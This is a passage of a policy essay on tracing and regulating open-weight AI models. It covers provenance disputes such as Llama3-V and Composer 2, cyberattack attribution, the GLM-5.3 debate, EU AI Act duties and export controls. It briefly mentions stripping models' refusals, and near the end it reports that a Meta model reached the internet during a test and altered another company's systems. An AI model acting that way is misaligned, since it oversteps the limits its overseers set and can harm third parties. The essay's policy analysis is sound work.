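On about 1,000 images of these characters, the two models gave the same answer 87% of the time. Llama3-V got 236 images wrong and MiniCPM got 194 wrong, with 182 images in common. If there were exactly 1,000 images, both models were right on 1,000 − (236 + 194 − 182) = 752. Since they agreed on about 870, they must have given the same wrong answer on about 118. Two models that had learned the script separately would also agree when both were right, but they would be unlikely to make so many identical mistakes.

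The team also compared other models built on Llama 3, and no other pair agreed on any image. But those models had presumably never learned the script, so the result shows only that the skill was rare, not how often two models that had both learned it would agree by chance.

A careful modifier could have avoided some of these traces by rewriting the code and replacing the tokenizer. The bamboo characters would have been much harder to hide, because nobody outside the MiniCPM team knew that the model could read them. Disguising the weights might not have helped either. When the team added random noise to its own model's weights, the result performed almost exactly like Llama3-V, so the team suspected that somebody had done the same. An unpublished skill can therefore work as an accidental watermark, although it becomes much less useful once the developer reveals it.

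The Llama3-V team deleted pzc163's complaint from their project page and took down the model. By then people had downloaded it several thousand times, and the MiniCPM team posted a copy for others to examine. The evidence survived because released weights can't be recalled, which is usually considered a drawback of open weights.

The tests left little doubt about which base model had been copied, but they could not show which team member had copied it. TechNode's *Stanford AI project authors apologize for plagiarizing Chinese large language model* (2024) reports that two team members apologised for failing to check that the work was original, said they would withdraw the model, and said that a third had written the code. Checking their account would require messages, drafts and testimony, which the weights do not contain. The consequences were academic rather than legal, at least at first.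 Times Higher Education's *Chinese media turns Stanford AI plagiarism into 'propaganda'* (2024) reports that the two undergraduates admitted failing to credit the Chinese researchers.

### Composer 2 and Kimi K2.5

Cursor, which sells an AI coding tool, launched a model called Composer 2 in March 2026. Users noticed references to Kimi, a Moonshot AI model, and asked the company to explain. eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot's Kimi Tech* (2026) reports that Cursor then confirmed it had built Composer 2 on Kimi K2.5.

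This trace was much easier to remove than knowledge of bamboo characters. If Cursor had cleaned up the names before launch, users would not have had this clue, and outsiders without the weights would have needed a black-box test.

It isn't clear that such a test would have worked. Lee Robinson, a vice-president at Cursor, said that only about a quarter of the computing power used to train Composer 2 went into the base model. If so, Cursor's own training used about three times as much as Moonshot's. Relative to its base model, Composer 2 then had far more further training than the mathematics model Llemma, and Zhu and colleagues had the weights when they linked Llemma to Llama 2. Cursor has the most reason to emphasise its own contribution, but Composer 2 can still be a derivative of Kimi K2.5 even if Cursor did most of the training.

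Cursor modified and operated the model and sold it under its own name, so nobody had to search for the modifier or the operator. Testing the model could not show whether Cursor owed Moonshot credit or payment, because that depended on Kimi K2.5's licence and on any agreement between the companies.

### How often attribution succeeds

The people behind Llama3-V and Composer 2 had named themselves, and what outsiders had to discover was which base model each had used. The two cases are good evidence that outsiders can identify an undeclared base model, but almost no evidence about whether they can find an anonymous operator. After an attack, an investigator can usually list the few open-weight models capable enough to have been used, but has no idea who was using one.

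The malicious fine-tunes that Casper and colleagues mention raise the same difficulty. Identifying the original model behind a fine-tune may help that model's developer understand how people misuse it, but investigators need another way to find the people who used the fine-tune.

Successful cases also can't show how often attribution succeeds, because we only hear about an undeclared base model after somebody has found it. If outsiders had found two such models, the news reports would look the same whether there were ten in total, which would make concealment risky, or a thousand, which would make it fairly safe. The known cases also over-represent careless companies, because a company that leaves no clues doesn't make the news. Cursor's users, for example, found a name that the company had left in.

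A blind trial could measure how often investigators trace models correctly. An independent organisation would prepare derivatives of known origin, disguise some of them, and ask investigators to trace them all. Because it would know each model's origin, it could count failures as well as successes. The result would still depend on whether the organisation disguised its models as well as someone determined to hide a model's origin would.

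Another approach is to have two teams search the same collection of models separately. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the first team finds 40 undeclared derivatives and the second finds 30, with 12 on both lists. The first team found 12 of the second team's 30, or 40%. If it also found 40% of all undeclared derivatives, there are about 100 in total. This estimate assumes that the second team is equally likely to find a model whether or not the first team found it. In practice both teams would find the badly hidden models and miss the well hidden ones, so the true total would probably be higher than 100. Neither approach would count models that people keep private.

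### Attacks with public tools

Investigators of cyberattacks dealt with shared tools long before open-weight models existed. Mimikatz, for example, is a free, open-source program that extracts passwords from Windows computers. Criminals use it, and so do spies and the security testers whom companies hire to break in. Finding it on a computer therefore does little to narrow the list of suspects.

Investigators look for whatever differs from one user of the tool to the next, such as when the attacker was active, which servers they used, whom they chose as victims and what they did after getting in. A rare private version of a public tool can link two break-ins, even if it doesn't identify the attacker. Investigators more often learn names from mistakes, such as registering a server with an e-mail address that also appears on a personal account, or from payment records that the police obtain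 through a court.

Like Mimikatz, an unaltered copy of GLM-5.3 is a poor clue to who is responsible, because too many people have it. An unusual derivative would be a better clue. If investigators found the same privately fine-tuned model on machines in two cases, they would have good reason to look for a connection.

Investigators would first need to find the model. Attackers often have to put an ordinary hacking tool on the victim's computer, where it may stay behind. A language model can remain on the attacker's own machine and send only commands. The victim's records then contain those commands, which may look much like ones a person typed. The Toronto worm was an exception because it installed its model's weights on some of the machines it infected.

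AI may also make an attack's difficulty less useful as a clue to who carried it out. When only a few groups were capable of a particular attack, its difficulty narrowed the list of suspects. In Hinton (2026), *AI Lets One Attacker Look Like A Nation-State*, Jake Bernardes, chief information security officer at Gambit Security, argues that AI agents now let one unskilled attacker pass for a state. His company sells security, so he has an interest in the claim, but a larger pool of capable attackers would make attribution harder. If nothing else distinguishes the groups that could have carried out an attack, each has a 20% chance of being responsible when there are five of them and a 0.2% chance when there are 500, so investigators would need more evidence of other kinds.

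Closed models contribute to this problem too, but after an attack the provider can search its logs for matching requests. No provider has such logs for people who run GLM-5.3 on their own hardware. Any public list of attacks tied to particular AI models will therefore probably overrepresent closed models, even if criminals use open ones just as often.

### The search for attacks with GLM-5.3

GLM-5.3 is a good test of the claim that released models can be tracked, because its identity isn't in doubt. Anyone can see on Hugging Face how many people downloaded it and which derivatives they published. If the warnings about its hacking ability were right, we would expect some of those people to have used it to attack somebody.

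Nathan Lambert, who writes the AI newsletter Interconnects, looked for signs of this in *The cyber risk discourse is broken* (October 2026). He returned to the question on 30 October in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026), which recalls what people predicted in April, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. The podcaster Rob Wiblin said it would be "an actual disaster" if criminals or hostile states got hold of the model. Anthropic wrote that the spread of such abilities could have severe consequences.

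Lambert argued that GLM-5.3 had reached the same level and that its weights had been public for over a month, yet there was little public evidence that much had changed. His timing is right, since Z.ai published the weights on 25 August, according to *GLM-5.3*. He inferred that the world would have been "more or less fine" even if Anthropic had accidentally released Mythos itself in April. He did expect more incidents, but as an acceleration of what was already happening rather than a sudden jump.

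The inference about April is weaker than the observation about GLM-5.3. In the four and a half months between Anthropic's announcement on 7 April and Z.ai's release, defenders used Mythos to find thousands of flaws in critical software. Attackers with Mythos in April could have targeted that software before anyone had found those flaws. If few people have done serious damage with GLM-5.3, one reason may be the head start that Anthropic's restrictions gave defenders.

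Lambert's observation is compatible with Fasano and colleagues' assessment that GLM-5.3's weak safeguards significantly increase the capabilities available to malicious actors. They measured what the model could do in simulated tests, while Lambert looked for what people had done with it.

One explanation for the lack of evidence is that there were few serious attacks. An attack requires more than a capable model, as Lambert illustrates with an experiment by the research group Epoch AI. Its staff used GLM-5.3 to build a website that could steal files from the computer of anyone who visited it in Firefox. A criminal would still have to get people to visit the site and then profit from the files. Some criminals may also have been slow to change methods that already worked.

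The other explanation is that people did use GLM-5.3 in attacks, but nobody connected the attacks with the model. Saxe, in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, expected attackers to use open-weight models to find previously unknown flaws "in the shadows", where no provider could see them. Public evidence would then be scarce even if there were many attacks.

The absence of reports proves little. If each attack with GLM-5.3 independently had a 1% chance of being publicly traced to the model within a month, the chance that none of 100 attacks would be traced in that time would be 0.99^100, or about 37%. It would take about 300 attacks for that chance to fall below 5%. If each attack had a 10% chance of being traced, it would take about 30. Nobody knows the real chance of an attack being traced, so Lambert's observation is compatible with either a dozen attacks or several hundred.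 It is better evidence against a catastrophe, since people would notice a collapse of banking or electricity supplies even if they couldn't name the model.

Lambert calls the warnings about open weights a falsifiable prediction. The prediction that critical systems will fail can be falsified, but a prediction about GLM-5.3's share of ordinary cybercrime is very hard to falsify without attribution.

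### What would distinguish the two explanations

The simplest check is to count all attacks, whatever tool the attackers used. If GLM-5.3 has led to many unattributed attacks, break-ins that rely on previously unknown flaws should have risen above their earlier trend after 25 August. But other models were improving at the same time. The Straits Times reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten simulated attacks in tests by Irregular, a much better result than GLM-5.3's, although the tests were not identical. GLM-5.3 would therefore not be the only possible cause of a rise, but the absence of a rise would be fairly good evidence that few people were attacking with it.

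Solved cases would provide more specific evidence. When the police seize an attacker's computer, they can look for model weights and for logs of what the model did. If they found GLM-5.3 on a quarter of the computers they examined, that would at least give an estimate of how common the model is among attackers who get caught. Seized computers would mainly reveal attackers who run the model themselves. To find those who rent it, companies that host the model could search their records for customers who had targeted known victims.

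### The October vulnerabilities

Soon after Lambert's first article, researchers disclosed a series of critical flaws in widely used software, and people began to speak of "Black October". Two of the flaws were in PHP, the programming language behind roughly three-quarters of websites whose language can be identified. Mondaq's *Be Prepared* (2026) gives a chronology:

- On 1 August, by its own account, the security company Calif found the flaws with the help of a language model.
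- On 17 October, Amazon saw somebody try to exploit them on a honeypot, a decoy computer that defenders set up to attract attacks.
- On 21 October, the PHP Foundation disclosed the flaws and released fixes. Amazon then reported that attackers were exploiting them widely.

The attempt on the honeypot came 53 days after the release of GLM-5.3's weights and four days before the public could have known about the flaws. How the attacker learned of them is unclear. Somebody who knew about them in confidence may have leaked the information, or the attacker may have found the flaws independently, perhaps with an AI model. The PHP Foundation accuses another company, Chainguard, of sharing details of the fix about six hours too early on 21 October, but that can't explain an attempt on 17 October.

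GLM-5.3 can't have been the model Calif used, because Z.ai hadn't yet announced it. Wiz, another security company, said it had found the flaws with its own AI tool and models from Google and OpenAI. The attackers could have used GLM-5.3, a closed model or no model at all. A honeypot records the requests it receives but not the software used to write them. Once the fixes were out, any attacker could also compare the old code with the new to find where the flaws had been, and experts warned that AI tools made this easy.

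These events make it harder to argue that AI has changed little in cybersecurity, though they don't show how much GLM-5.3 contributed. They also show that missing attribution is a realistic explanation, since attackers exploited the flaws widely and Mondaq's account identifies neither an attacker nor a model used in the attacks.

By 30 October, Lambert largely stood by his earlier view but was "nervous" about it, and he noted that he is not a cybersecurity expert. He expected a costly period in which the software industry would have to change how it works, and he no longer thought "fine" was quite the right word for that. He also mentioned a suspected theft of billions of dollars from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, but considered it a poor indicator because the cryptocurrency industry has had large thefts for years.

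### Who answers for the harm

Even if investigators could name everyone involved, somebody would still have to decide who was responsible. *Responsibility follows control*, an essay on dri.es by the founder of the free website-building software Drupal, proposes that each party should answer for the choices it controlled. A developer controls training, testing and release. A model hub controls which checks it runs on uploaded files and what it displays about a model's origin. A company that builds a product controls which data and tools the model can reach, and users control whether they deliberately misuse it.

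Suppose someone removes GLM-5.3's refusals and publishes the result, and a criminal uses it to break into a clinic's computers. The criminal is clearly responsible. The modifier, the hub and Z.ai are also partly responsible under the principle, because each could have prevented this use of the model by choosing differently. But the principle provides no way to divide the blame or to decide whether the smaller shares should lead to any penalty.

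Responsibility then depends largely on what each party could foresee. Z.ai could not have known about this criminal, but it could be almost certain that somebody would remove the refusals. The modifier knew the refusals were gone, but may have removed them for security research. How much such knowledge matters legally depends on the country, and the four parties here might be in four different countries.

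dri.es draws two comparisons that pull in different directions. The Drupal project isn't responsible when somebody builds a fraudulent website with its code, although it is responsible for how it handles reports of security flaws. In many American states, however, a bar can be liable if it serves a visibly drunk customer who later hurts someone. A developer that releases weights is unlike the bar because it never sees the customer, so it can't turn away the one who is dangerous. It also chose a form of release in which nobody would be able to. People who think that choice is innocent will find the comparison with Drupal more convincing, and people who think it is the main problem will prefer the bar.

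The principle also assumes that someone can find the parties. If the criminal can't be identified and the modifier used a pseudonym, nobody bears their shares of responsibility. The clinic's lawyers will then turn to the parties they can find, which are the developer, the hub and any company that hosted the model.

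## What hosts, distributors and regulators can do with this knowledge

Model hubs and hosting companies can take down a page or turn away a customer without waiting for a lawsuit, as soon as they learn that a model breaks a licence or no longer refuses harmful requests. Whether this restores a boundary depends on how much whoever modified or runs the model needs from the company, and how easily they could get it elsewhere.

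### Model hubs

A hub can remove a model, require uploaders to declare its parent and licence, and restrict who downloads it. It can also run provenance tests on new uploads and correct a page that names the wrong parent. These powers mostly help preserve the limit on permitted use. If a developer bans surveillance and somebody publishes a derivative without the ban, the hub can restore the notice or take the page down. Required declarations would help, although in simulations they made little difference unless they covered most undocumented models.

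Taking models down does less to protect trained refusals. If Hugging Face took down its thousands of "abliterated" models, people who can't remove refusals themselves would have to look elsewhere, but anyone who can needs only the original model and a few minutes. A hub also can't contain copies that people have already downloaded.

Strict removal would also make tracking harder. Most of what anyone knows about derivatives comes from people who publish them where others can count them. If a hub deleted altered models, many of these people would probably move to file-sharing networks, which keep no central record.

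The hub could instead keep the model up and identify the people who download it. In its guidelines on general-purpose AI models, the European Commission (2025) accepts user verification as compatible with an open-source licence, provided it doesn't unfairly discriminate, for example by country of origin. Investigators would then have a list of recipients, although any of them could share the model with others.

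In *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, MacCarthy (2026) argues that the US should ban models that fail a safety assessment, and thinks it could enforce the ban through hubs and cloud companies. Users need a site such as Hugging Face to get the weights, or a company such as Amazon to run them, and both are subject to US law. A ban would push a dangerous model into underground channels that ordinary companies and users seldom use. He accepts that facilities outside US jurisdiction are a gap, and hopes that cooperation with China can close it.

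This is convincing for casual users, but people can also share weights directly and run them on their own machines. MacCarthy compares the ban with gun control, which works in many countries although some criminals still get guns. Confiscating a gun takes it out of use, but deleting a file leaves every other copy in place, so the comparison is weaker than it looks.

### Companies that run models for others

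An inference host, which runs a model and sells access to it, can restore much of the control the developer gave up, though only over its own customers. It can enforce the licence, add filters to a model that no longer refuses harmful requests, and limit which networks an agent can reach. If a developer announces a serious fault, the host can switch all its customers to another model the same day.

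A company that only rents out processors can check customers' identities and close an account after a complaint. But it would have to inspect a customer's private work to find out which model they run. Many customers have good reasons to refuse this, such as protecting medical records or trade secrets.

Someone who modifies a model and wants to avoid both kinds of company can look for a less careful host, perhaps abroad, or run the model at home. Whether running it at home is realistic depends mainly on the model's size.

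### How much hardware a model needs

The memory that a model's weights take up is

bytes = number of weights × bits per weight / 8

The table applies this at 4 bits per weight, a common level of compression, and shows how many Nvidia H100 processors, each with 80 gigabytes of memory, are needed to hold the compressed weights.

| Model | Weights | Memory | H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 1,400 GB | 18 |
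| GLM-5.4 | 750 billion | 375 GB | 5 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 27 billion | 13.5 GB | 1 |

These are minimum figures, since a running model also needs memory for its intermediate results. At about $25,000 each, the 18 processors for Kimi K3 would cost $450,000, excluding servers. Newer processors have more memory, so Kimi K3 would need fewer, but it would still need a server with several of them. The 27-billion-weight model fits on a single gaming graphics card.

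Few people will buy the hardware for Kimi K3, but many could rent it. At $2 an hour per processor, renting 18 costs $36 an hour, so the model's size does little to price attackers out. But it does make most of them rent from a company, which has a record of their payments and can refuse to serve them.

Hosts lose this advantage when smaller models reach the same ability. Z.ai released GLM-5.4 in November 2026, and The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* reports the company's claim that a new design lets GLM-5.4 match models with two to three trillion weights. If so, that level of performance now requires five H100s instead of 13 to 19. However, the company is describing its own product, and five H100s are still far more hardware than a home computer has.

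Palisade's self-replication experiment provides some independent evidence. Qwen3.6-27B succeeded more often than Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, an earlier model with more than four times as many weights. But that was one task, and the larger model uses only about 10 billion of its weights for each token, so the smaller one does more computation per token.

Neither comparison gives a reliable rate. As an illustration, if the size needed for a given ability halved every year, getting from 2.8 trillion weights to 27 billion would take almost seven years. If it halved every six months, it would take about three years and four months. Large models will presumably have gained new abilities by then, and hosts could still monitor the use of those, but not the use of abilities Kimi K3 has today.

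### What the law asks of modifiers

Regulators can also place duties on those who modify models. Under the EU's AI Act, a provider is whoever develops a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and places it on the market under its own name. Providers must document the model and publish a summary of its training content, with some exemptions for open-source releases. If the model poses what the Act calls systemic risk, the provider must also test it, reduce the risks and report serious incidents.

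According to the European Commission, someone who modifies a model becomes a provider only if they significantly change its generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Even then, the modifier only has to document the modification. But if the original model was classed as posing systemic risk, so is the modified one, and the modifier must notify the Commission and take on the additional duties that apply to such models.

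For a model with 10 billion weights trained on 10 trillion tokens, the one-third threshold equals the computing power needed to train on another 3.3 trillion tokens. That is about 330,000 times as much as fine-tuning on 10 million tokens uses.

Cursor's Composer 2 is a rare modification that would probably qualify. Cursor says the further training used about three times as much computing power as the original training, or nine times the threshold.

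The test leaves out most of the modifications that could take a model out of bounds. Removing a model's refusals takes minutes, merging models takes almost no computing power, and improving agent software requires no training.

Because the one-third threshold is only indicative, a regulator could still argue that removing a dangerous model's refusals is a significant change in systemic risk. According to the law blog Technology's Legal Edge, the Commission wants significance assessed case by case. But the European Commission's *General FAQ* says that modifiers become providers only in "exceptional circumstances", when they exceed the threshold. The guidelines say that few modifications currently exceed it and that the test is mainly forward-looking.

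The Commission justifies the threshold by arguing that the original provider cannot reasonably foresee how such a large modification will change the systemic risk, so the modifier should assess it. This argument, which bears on premise 3, implies that the effects of smaller modifications are either foreseeable or unimportant, but the research on emergent misalignment suggests that some are both important and unforeseeable.

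An odd rule also applies to modifiers who don't know how much computing power the developer used and can't estimate it. For a model with systemic risk, they use a third of 10^25 operations as the threshold instead. If the developer used 2 × 10^25 operations but didn't disclose it, the threshold for these modifiers is half what it would otherwise be.

The Act also doesn't require modifiers to tell the original provider what they have done, although providers of models with systemic risk must keep assessing that risk. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) advises providers to use contracts that require modifiers to report changes and submit to audits. Such contracts can work between two companies that know each other. A developer can put the same terms in a public licence, but has no practical way to audit people it can't identify.

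The guidelines are not legally binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. The July 2026 changes to the Act mainly postponed duties for high-risk systems (Legal 500, *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus*, 2026), and providers of general-purpose models already have to comply. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine providers up to 3% of turnover or €15 million (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026). For an open-weight model, restricting access could mean removing it from hubs and hosted services in the EU, but this wouldn't affect the copies people already have.

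The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information later that month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives it as 29 August. In some of the requests, the Office asked how providers monitor models once they are on the market. The developer of an open-weight model could report what hubs and cooperating hosts know, but could say little about private copies.

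*On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) recommends starting with voluntary guidance for modifiers, and regulating the original developers to reduce the risks of modification. It also compares AI with other industries, including aviation, where modified aircraft need certification. Such a requirement would be harder to enforce for AI, because a modifier can keep a model on a laptop, while an airline can't easily hide an aircraft from inspectors. Regulating the original developers avoids that problem, because there are far fewer of them. But a developer can't restrict modifications once the weights are public, so for open-weight models such rules mostly have to work before release, through measures like data filtering and worst-case tests.

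### What operators control

Operators have the most control over containment. A model can generate a command to delete a database, but the operator decides whether the agent has permission to run it. dri.es lists measures operators can use, including isolation, audit logs, limits on how often an agent can act, human approval and ways to undo changes. These work even if the model no longer refuses anything, and the operator doesn't need to know which model it was derived from.

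An operator can also check the licence terms before use and add filters to back up the model's refusals. These measures help the accounting firm, which wants its agent to stay in one folder. They don't stop operators who want to cause harm, because those operators would have to set the limits themselves. Regulators can require safeguards in products that companies sell, but not in systems they don't know exist.

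### Export controls

The United States recently extended export controls to companies that rent out computing power. Under a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, suppliers need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know it will provide a large amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China or other restricted countries (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). The limit is equivalent to about 330 of Nvidia's more advanced chips, according to VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips*.

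If a data centre won't provide information about its customers, the law presumes that the supplier knows of a prohibited use, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). This is a considerable change, because the government had previously advised that providing computing capacity fell outside its export rules (WilmerHale, *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips*, 2026).

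The rule shows that a government can push hosts to find out who their customers are, but it would hardly help track a released model. Running one copy of Kimi K3 takes 18 H100s, far below the limit, and the rule depends on where the customer is headquartered, not on which model the customer runs. A criminal in Canada could rent the same hardware without triggering the rule.

It mainly affects unreleased models. The Business Times, citing anonymous sources, reports that Moonshot expects the gap between major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all overseas computing power. Z.ai's next flagship, GLM-5.5, could slip into 2027. But the sources also attribute delays to American companies' measures against distillation, and Moonshot has been looking for capacity in Europe. Data centres that already serve such customers have until 17 February 2027 to get permission, and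 the government will decide case by case, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026).

The same rule repealed a US export control on model weights, as Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security had introduced that control in January 2025 for certain advanced closed-weight models, so it never applied to open ones. The government can still act against a hosted model. In June 2026, Khawam reports, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models worldwide, which nobody could do to the open-weight GLM-5.3.

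The US government has considered measures against Chinese developers too. A government panel approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms to the Entity List, which restricts exports to listed organisations, but the administration held off, according to *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026). Lawfare reports that officials also considered listing Moonshot and making US companies liable for hosting Chinese models. By mid-October they had listed no Chinese open-weight developer over the distillation allegations, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (Zhou, 2026).

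Making hosts liable for the models they carry would enforce limits mainly on users who depend on American hosts, and many of those users are ordinary businesses. A licensing system for weights might face a free-speech challenge. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) thinks it is unclear whether weights count as speech in US law, but argues for building in free-speech protections either way.

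China's government is better placed to stop Chinese releases because it can act before the developer publishes. In October 2026 it proposed requiring export licences for the core technology of certain large models, including their weights. According to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), the requirement would cover any model that took at least 10^26 operations to train, has at least two trillion weights, or ranks among the world's top ten on any of several measures. No released Chinese model is thought to have taken that many operations to train, but Kimi K3 has more than two trillion weights.

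GLM-5.4 is well below the size threshold, although Z.ai claims it performs like models above the threshold. The ranking criterion might still include it. A rule based on size alone would cover less as small models improve, which is also the weakness of tracking through hosts.

The draft does not apply to weights that are already public, which amounts to accepting premise 1. According to Shivam, it also does not cover access through an API or website, so a Chinese developer could keep its foreign customers by hosting a model and withholding the weights. The consultation ran until 15 November, and ChinaTalk points out that developers had a reason to publish large models before the rules became final.

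### The dispute over open weights

The American companies that defended open weights in July 2026 were responding to the possibility of such restrictions, in a letter that eventually had more than 230 signatories. They accept most of premise 4, conceding that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. They also acknowledge "real and distinct risks" but deny that these justify a ban. According to CBS News, they argue that open models let more people find and fix vulnerabilities, and that defenders need models as capable as those attackers use. Hugging Face's use of GLM-5.2 after the July attack supports the second point. But while better defence offsets the harm done when the limits on a model are lost, it doesn't restore those limits.

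Anthropic's Dario Amodei replied that open weights might equally make safeguards harder to develop. He accepts the premises about recall and alteration and largely accepts the one about tracking, but his call for mandatory tests before release implies that premise 3 is at least partly false. Worst-case tests like OpenAI's give some support to that view.

MacCarthy also wants open-weight models tested, and objects that the US government's voluntary safety reviews apparently exclude them. His example is Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1, which reached the internet during a test and altered another company's systems. Meta plans to release the weights of the model's successor, and MacCarthy sees no reason why this should exempt the successor from the same scrutiny.

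Testers can remove an open-weight model's refusals before testing it, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. This answers critics who say testing is pointless when anyone can remove the safeguards afterwards. MacCarthy's answer is that people can remove safeguards from closed models too, for example by fine-tuning. That is true, but it is a weaker answer because the host of a closed model can watch for this and intervene.

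Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, propose that developers should openly release more capable models only when there is credible evidence that they can manage the risks. They accept that nobody can recall a released model or guarantee its safeguards, and they put little trust in licences, citing the alleged use of Meta's models for Chinese military purposes, which the licence prohibited. They also point out that one company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous, so a standard that only some developers follow would achieve little.

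dri.es agrees that a developer can't withdraw every copy, monitor its use or preserve its safeguards, but denies that control therefore disappears. The essay would extend its principle from blame to regulation, with separate duties for developers, hubs, product builders and users, much as car makers and drivers have separate duties. This is a good account of how to protect containment in ordinary products. It is less persuasive about a capable user acting alone, who may control everything that matters.

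Under the essay's proposal, a government could block a release only if the model made catastrophic harm much easier than closed models and other existing tools already do, and if blocking it would meaningfully reduce the danger. In July 2026, before GLM-5.3 was released, the essay's author had seen no public evidence that any open-weight model met the first condition, but thought one eventually would.

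The first condition is close to marginal risk, which Kapoor and colleagues proposed in 2024 as a way to judge open models. Marginal risk is the risk a release adds to what people can already do without it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that criminals would carry out 100 serious attacks a year using existing tools, and 110 if a developer released a new model. The model's marginal risk is ten attacks a year, even if criminals use it in 60 of the 110. The case for blocking the release is weaker still if some criminals would switch to a similar foreign model, so that blocking it prevents only two attacks.

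This test is compatible with all four premises. Every boundary a developer intended may fail, and the release may still add little harm if equally capable models are already available. The added harm is hard to measure when nobody can tell how many attacks involve a particular model. The result also depends on the baseline, so a regulator using this test would face the same problem OpenAI did with gpt-oss, which is that small increases accumulate.
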